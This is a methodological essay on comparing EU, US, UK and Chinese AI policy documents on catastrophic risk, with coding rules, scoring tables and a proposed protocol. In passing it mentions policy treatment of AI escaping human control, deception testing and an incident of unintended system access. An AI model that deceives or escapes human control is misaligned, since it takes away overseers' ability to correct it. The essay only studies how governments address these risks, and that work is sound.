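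### When the detail is in another document

Only the AI Act's preamble and the Code of Practice mention biological weapons and loss of control. A study that counts only the Act's articles will therefore understate what European policy covers, while one that treats the Code as part of the Act will overstate what the law requires. Schwab and colleagues report that the Digital Omnibus deleted the Commission's power to give a code general validity across the EU, so the gap between the present Code and the law may be permanent.

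In China, guidance can later become binding rules. Coders could give an early document credit for the rule that might follow, but drafts can lose content as they are revised. The generative AI standard, for example, lost its reference to chemical and biological weapons.

Schwab and colleagues decide whether each document belongs in their dataset without considering related documents, so a law does not qualify through the rules made under it, or a guidance document through its parent law. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI policy in North Carolina and other US states, instead follows each commitment to whatever has to enforce it, such as a later statute, an agency rule, a budget line or a contract clause. The paper calls this the "enforcement handoff". The method suits China well because a coder can record that a recommendation on agents depends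 on a mandatory standard still being drafted, without counting the standard as if it already existed.

### Documents that outsiders cannot read

The published record leaves out the classified American tests of cyber capabilities, the UK institute's methods for testing chemical and biological risks, and the policy documents that the Chinese Communist Party circulates only internally. These omissions probably lower the counts for weapons and cyberattacks much more than those for privacy or copyright.

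Schwab and colleagues excluded defence and national-security documents because nobody can tell an unpublished document from one that does not exist. This rule is sensible for their study of civilian policy, but applying it to the US would remove a good part of the federal government's work on extreme risk.

Their treatment of missing provisions is more useful here. The team recorded a "confirmed absence" when a researcher had searched every type of source for a jurisdiction and found nothing, which was the case for 205 of its 587 records. It recorded "coverage uncertain" when the search was incomplete. A study of the four governments would need one more code, "not public", for documents that officials have mentioned but not released. This code would apply to the classified American tests, which are known from the public order that created them.

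### Comparing whatever does the same job

Comparative lawyers have long had to compare institutions that look very different on paper, and their best-known method for doing so is functional equivalence. Michaels (2006) explains in *The Functional Method of Comparative Law* that, on this view, two institutions are comparable if they fulfil similar functions, even if their legal doctrines differ or one of them is not a legal institution. The shared function serves as the *tertium comparationis*, the common standard against which the researcher measures both.

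The EU's AI Office can demand access to a powerful model and test it for catastrophic capabilities. The UK institute and the American centre do this kind of outside testing by agreement with the company. A count based on whether a jurisdiction has outside testing would therefore include the UK, which a count of statutes would miss.

China's security assessment for chatbots focuses on content and fairness, so it isn't a fourth example, though it resembles one. CAICT's planned tests for deception and loss of control are closer, although no rule requires developers to pass them. Comparing documents by function therefore matches some that differ in form and excludes others that only look alike.

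Michaels adds that functionalists study responses to events more than the wording of rules. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the European Commission demanded information from OpenAI, the White House obtained a voluntary accord on unintended access to computer systems, and TC260 included what is probably the same case in its framework. Comparing these responses reveals more about how the three governments treat loss of control than counting uses of the phrase would.

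Michaels calls "the functional method" a misnomer, since there are several such methods and some projects that use the name are not functional at all. In an abstract of the same chapter, Michaels judges the method strong for understanding and comparing laws but weak for evaluating them. The method can show that the AI Office and the UK institute do overlapping work, but not which government should rank higher. The result also depends on which job the researcher chooses to compare. If the job were punishing a developer whose model causes a disaster, the comparison would exclude the UK institute and include California's attorney general.

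### One codebook for matched documents

Political scientists in the Comparative Agendas Project keep the type of document constant instead. The project grew out of work by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who tracked attention to subjects such as nuclear power and pesticides in more than 22,000 media stories and 6,500 congressional hearings. They coded titles and abstracts rather than reading every text closely, because they wanted to measure how much attention a subject got over decades.

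*The Comparative Agendas Project* (Baumgartner, Breunig and Grossman, 2019) describes how teams covering the EU, 18 countries and two US states sorted bills, laws, budgets, government speeches, parliamentary questions and other records with versions of one codebook. Researchers can then compare laws with laws and speeches with speeches. If a legislature produces hundreds of failed bills, they raise its count of bills but not its count of laws.

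The Comparative Agendas Project took years to make its national codebooks comparable. National teams had adapted the American original to their own politics, and 15 projects together had more than 450 subtopics, up from 225. Shaun Bevan, who led the work to reconcile them, visited each team, graded its work on a common coding exercise using British Acts of Parliament, and drew up "crosswalks" that convert each national code into a shared one. The current *Master Topics Codebook* (2022) has 21 major topics and 220 subtopics.

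Coding AI policy with this codebook would not be enough to measure attention to catastrophic risk, because the project codes the policy in a document rather than the problem officials want to address. Bevan gives the example of terrorism, which can lead to separate policies on airline safety, immigration and military intelligence. Policies on AI catastrophe would be split across categories in the same way. Rules on DNA orders might go under health or science, and rules on protecting power grids under energy or defence. Bevan's solution is to search the underlying texts for the problem, which brings back the difficulties with keywords. China is also missing from the project's 2019 list of datasets.

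What carries over is the principle of matching. A party leader's speech belongs beside another leader's speech, and a technical standard beside another standard.

### When a category stretches too far

Both methods face an objection that the political scientist Giovanni Sartori made in his 1970 article *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*. Researchers who stretch a concept to cover more countries tend to make its meaning less precise, a problem he called "conceptual stretching".

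Putting AI policy documents from different legal systems in one category can require stretching its definition. A category called "regulation of catastrophic risk" could include both Article 55 of the AI Act and the UK institute's research agenda only if it meant something like "official activity on the subject". The dataset would then count both the EU and the UK as regulating catastrophic risk, and hide the fact that only the EU can fine a company. Broadening "catastrophic" to match the EU's "systemic" would have a similar effect, because the category would then include large-scale discrimination as well as bioweapons.

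Researchers who build these coding schemes mostly acknowledge this danger. Bevan writes that a coding system "inherently matches the context it is created in". Schwab and colleagues took many of their categories from the AI Act and accept that this partly explains the EU's high coverage.

The reply is that a broad category does no harm if its users know how broad it is and keep the more detailed data. Sartori himself recommended moving up a "ladder of abstraction", which means openly dropping attributes to reach a wider concept instead of pretending that the narrow one still fits. The Comparative Agendas Project turned this into a rule that researchers may split an existing code but never merge two. European teams split the single American code for immigration into several more detailed ones, which a conversion table can recombine. The American team, the Policy Agendas Project, includes both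 national and common codes in its datasets and recommends the common ones for comparisons between countries. John, in *The Policy Agendas Project*, reviewed the scheme's early use outside the US and concluded that the procedure was reliable and valid.

A single code for loss of control could have Apollo Research's three degrees as subcodes. Coders could then put both TC260's malfunctioning robot and its scenario of AI escaping human control under that code, while still recording them as different dangers.

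This answers the objection quite well for subjects, but some detail is still lost. Bevan had to combine topics such as policing in the crosswalks because the national teams could not draw the same boundary around them. Finer codes are also harder to apply. The Policy Agendas Project's *Topics Codebook* reports that coders for the American project trained until they agreed with earlier coders about 95% of the time on major topics but only 75% on subtopics.

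The ladder helps much less with legal force. Any category broad enough to include both a 3% fine and a nonbinding recommendation leaves out the most important difference between them, so legal force needs a separate code.

### A separate record of what binds

Recent AI studies have begun to record force in this way. Schwab and colleagues record each document's legal rank, the strength of its wording (such as "must", "should" or "may"), who has to act, and which risks the passage covers, with CBRN and loss of control coded separately. They also record whether the responsible body has enforcement powers. Without that information, the bodies that 11 jurisdictions in their sample had created to evaluate AI would have looked much the same, but only the European AI Office could act on what it found.

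Gaikwad and colleagues coded 49 documents from 19 US states, using five categories of binding status: in effect, enacted but not yet applicable, advisory, proposed, and absent. As of December 2026, the New York and Illinois laws fit the second category exactly. AGORA gives the AI Act and the Chinese framework the same label, but these categories would separate them.

They also separate a duty on an agency from a right that a person can enforce. North Carolina's framework for responsible AI, for instance, directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right. A study of catastrophic risk would similarly need to distinguish tasks for government from duties for developers. Trump's AI Action Plan contains several such tasks but no such duties.

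### Five texts, coded four ways

The effect of these choices is easiest to see on real documents. The table codes five of them on the four levels of attention, using these rules:

- Mention is how many of three dangers the text names: CBRN weapons, major cyberattacks, and AI outside human control.
- Provision is the strongest thing the text asks developers to do about them.
- Enforcement is the heaviest penalty that a public body can impose on a developer for failing to do it.
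- Resources are the staff or money of the body that has to act on the text.

| Text | Mention | Provision | Enforcement | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with its Code | 3 | Duty to assess and mitigate | 3% of turnover or EUR 15 million | 40 staff on AI safety |
| California SB 53 | 3 | Duty to publish and follow a safety framework | $1 million per violation | State office that receives reports |
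| US AI Action Plan | 2–3 | None | None | Testing centre with about $10 million |
| UK institute's research agenda | 2–3 | None | None | £66 million a year |
| China's Framework 3.0 | 3 | Recommendations | None | None identified |

The EU's mention score depends on Recital 110 and the Code's list of specified risks, and SB 53's depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. The Action Plan warns of cyberattacks and CBRN weapons but discusses control mainly in terms of reliability, so a coder could give it two or three points. The UK agenda could also get two or three, because it names cyber misuse and autonomous systems but includes its work on chemical and biological weapons under "dual-use science" without any detail. The TC260 framework covers control in Principle 1.5 and cyberattacks in section 2.2.3. The third point in its score relies on OhmyNews's summary of the framework's disaster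 risks.

The codes for provision come from Article 55 of the AI Act, from SB 53's requirement that large developers follow their published frameworks, and from TC260's advice that a person should approve an agent's high-risk operations. The Action Plan assigns tasks to federal agencies, and the UK agenda sets out work for the institute's own researchers.

The enforcement codes are based on Article 101 of the EU AI Act and the penalty clause in SB 53. The Action Plan's DNA screening doesn't count toward these codes because it applies to laboratories, not AI developers.

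The resources column is the weakest. None of its figures comes from the text listed beside it, and headcounts are hard to compare with budgets.

Measuring the share of each text that deals with catastrophic risk gives very different results. The narrow count below includes only the parts most directly about catastrophe, and the broad count adds borderline parts.

| Text | Unit | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
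| California SB 53 | Additions to state codes | 2 of 3 (67%) | Almost the whole text |
| UK institute's agenda | Risk domains | 3 of 6 (50%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| China's Framework 3.0 | First 28 risk entries | 2 of 28 (7%) | 5 of 28 (18%) |
| US AI Action Plan | Headed recommendations | 2 of 30 (7%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |
| EU AI Act | Articles | 1 of 113 (1%) | 14 of 113 (12%) |

The narrow count for the AI Act includes only Article 55. The broad count includes the whole chapter on general-purpose models, the seven articles on supervising their providers, and Article 101 on fines. SB 53 added a chapter on frontier developers, a chapter on whistleblowers, and a short section on a public computing project called CalCompute. Only the CalCompute section has little to do with catastrophe. The Action Plan's narrow count includes its recommendations on national-security testing and biosecurity, and the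 broad count adds those on control research and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The AI Act ranks first on enforcement and probably last on the share of its text about catastrophic risk. SB 53 ranks first on share of text and second on enforcement. The UK agenda has no legal force, but the institute behind it has by far the largest known budget in the table. Someone who wanted a particular government to rank first could probably find a measure that seems fair and gives that result.

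Adding the four levels together does not solve this. Suppose a researcher gives up to two points for each level. The UK agenda gets two for resources and one or two for mention, depending on how the coder reads "dual-use science", so its total is three or four. The Chinese framework gets two for mention and one for provision, a total of three, so it is either tied with the UK agenda or behind it. If the researcher counts provision double, the framework's total rises to four, and it is either tied or ahead.

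Some comparisons hold under any choice of weights. The AI Act with its Code scores at least as high as both SB 53 and the Chinese framework on all four levels. But that result depends on coding the Act and the Code together. If only the Act's binding articles counted, its score for mention would fall from three to zero, and a researcher who cared mainly about explicit warnings could rank it below the other two.

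### A minimum protocol

The five texts are not strictly comparable, because they are two statutes, a strategy, a research agenda and a piece of guidance. A better study would start by filling in a grid like this one.

| Type | EU | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act | Frontier laws of three states | None on frontier models | Cybersecurity Law |
| Strategy | AI Continent Action Plan | AI Action Plan | AI Opportunities Action Plan | "AI Plus" |
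| Official guidance | Code of Practice | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | Framework 3.0 |
| Leader's statement | Virkkunen in Dublin | Trump after Shenzhen | Burnham to a committee | Xi in Shanghai |

An empty cell, like the British one for law, is a finding, and researchers should not fill it with a document of another type. With the grid in place, five rules seem to be the least that a credible comparison needs:

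1. Compare within each row, and keep proposals apart from documents in force. A bill that failed may show what legislators worried about, but it says nothing about what companies must do.
2. Code content and force separately. Each passage gets one code for the danger it describes and others for its binding status, for who has to act, and for any later document that must enforce it.
3. Code the original language. Schwab and colleagues had no fluent reader for their Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean documents, so they used AI translation, checked it by translating back with a second model, and sent disagreements to experts. That is a reasonable fallback for 20 jurisdictions, but a study of four governments can find people who read Chinese.
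4. Publish the passage behind every code. Schwab and colleagues keep each provision word for word in both languages, but release those records only on request. A critic needs to see them to argue that a coder has mistaken a faulty robot for a threat to humanity.
5. Report a range from the narrow and broad readings, and claim an order only where the ranges don't overlap. On share of text, SB 53 and the UK agenda are clearly above the other three. The AI Act, the Action Plan and the Chinese framework have no reliable order among themselves.
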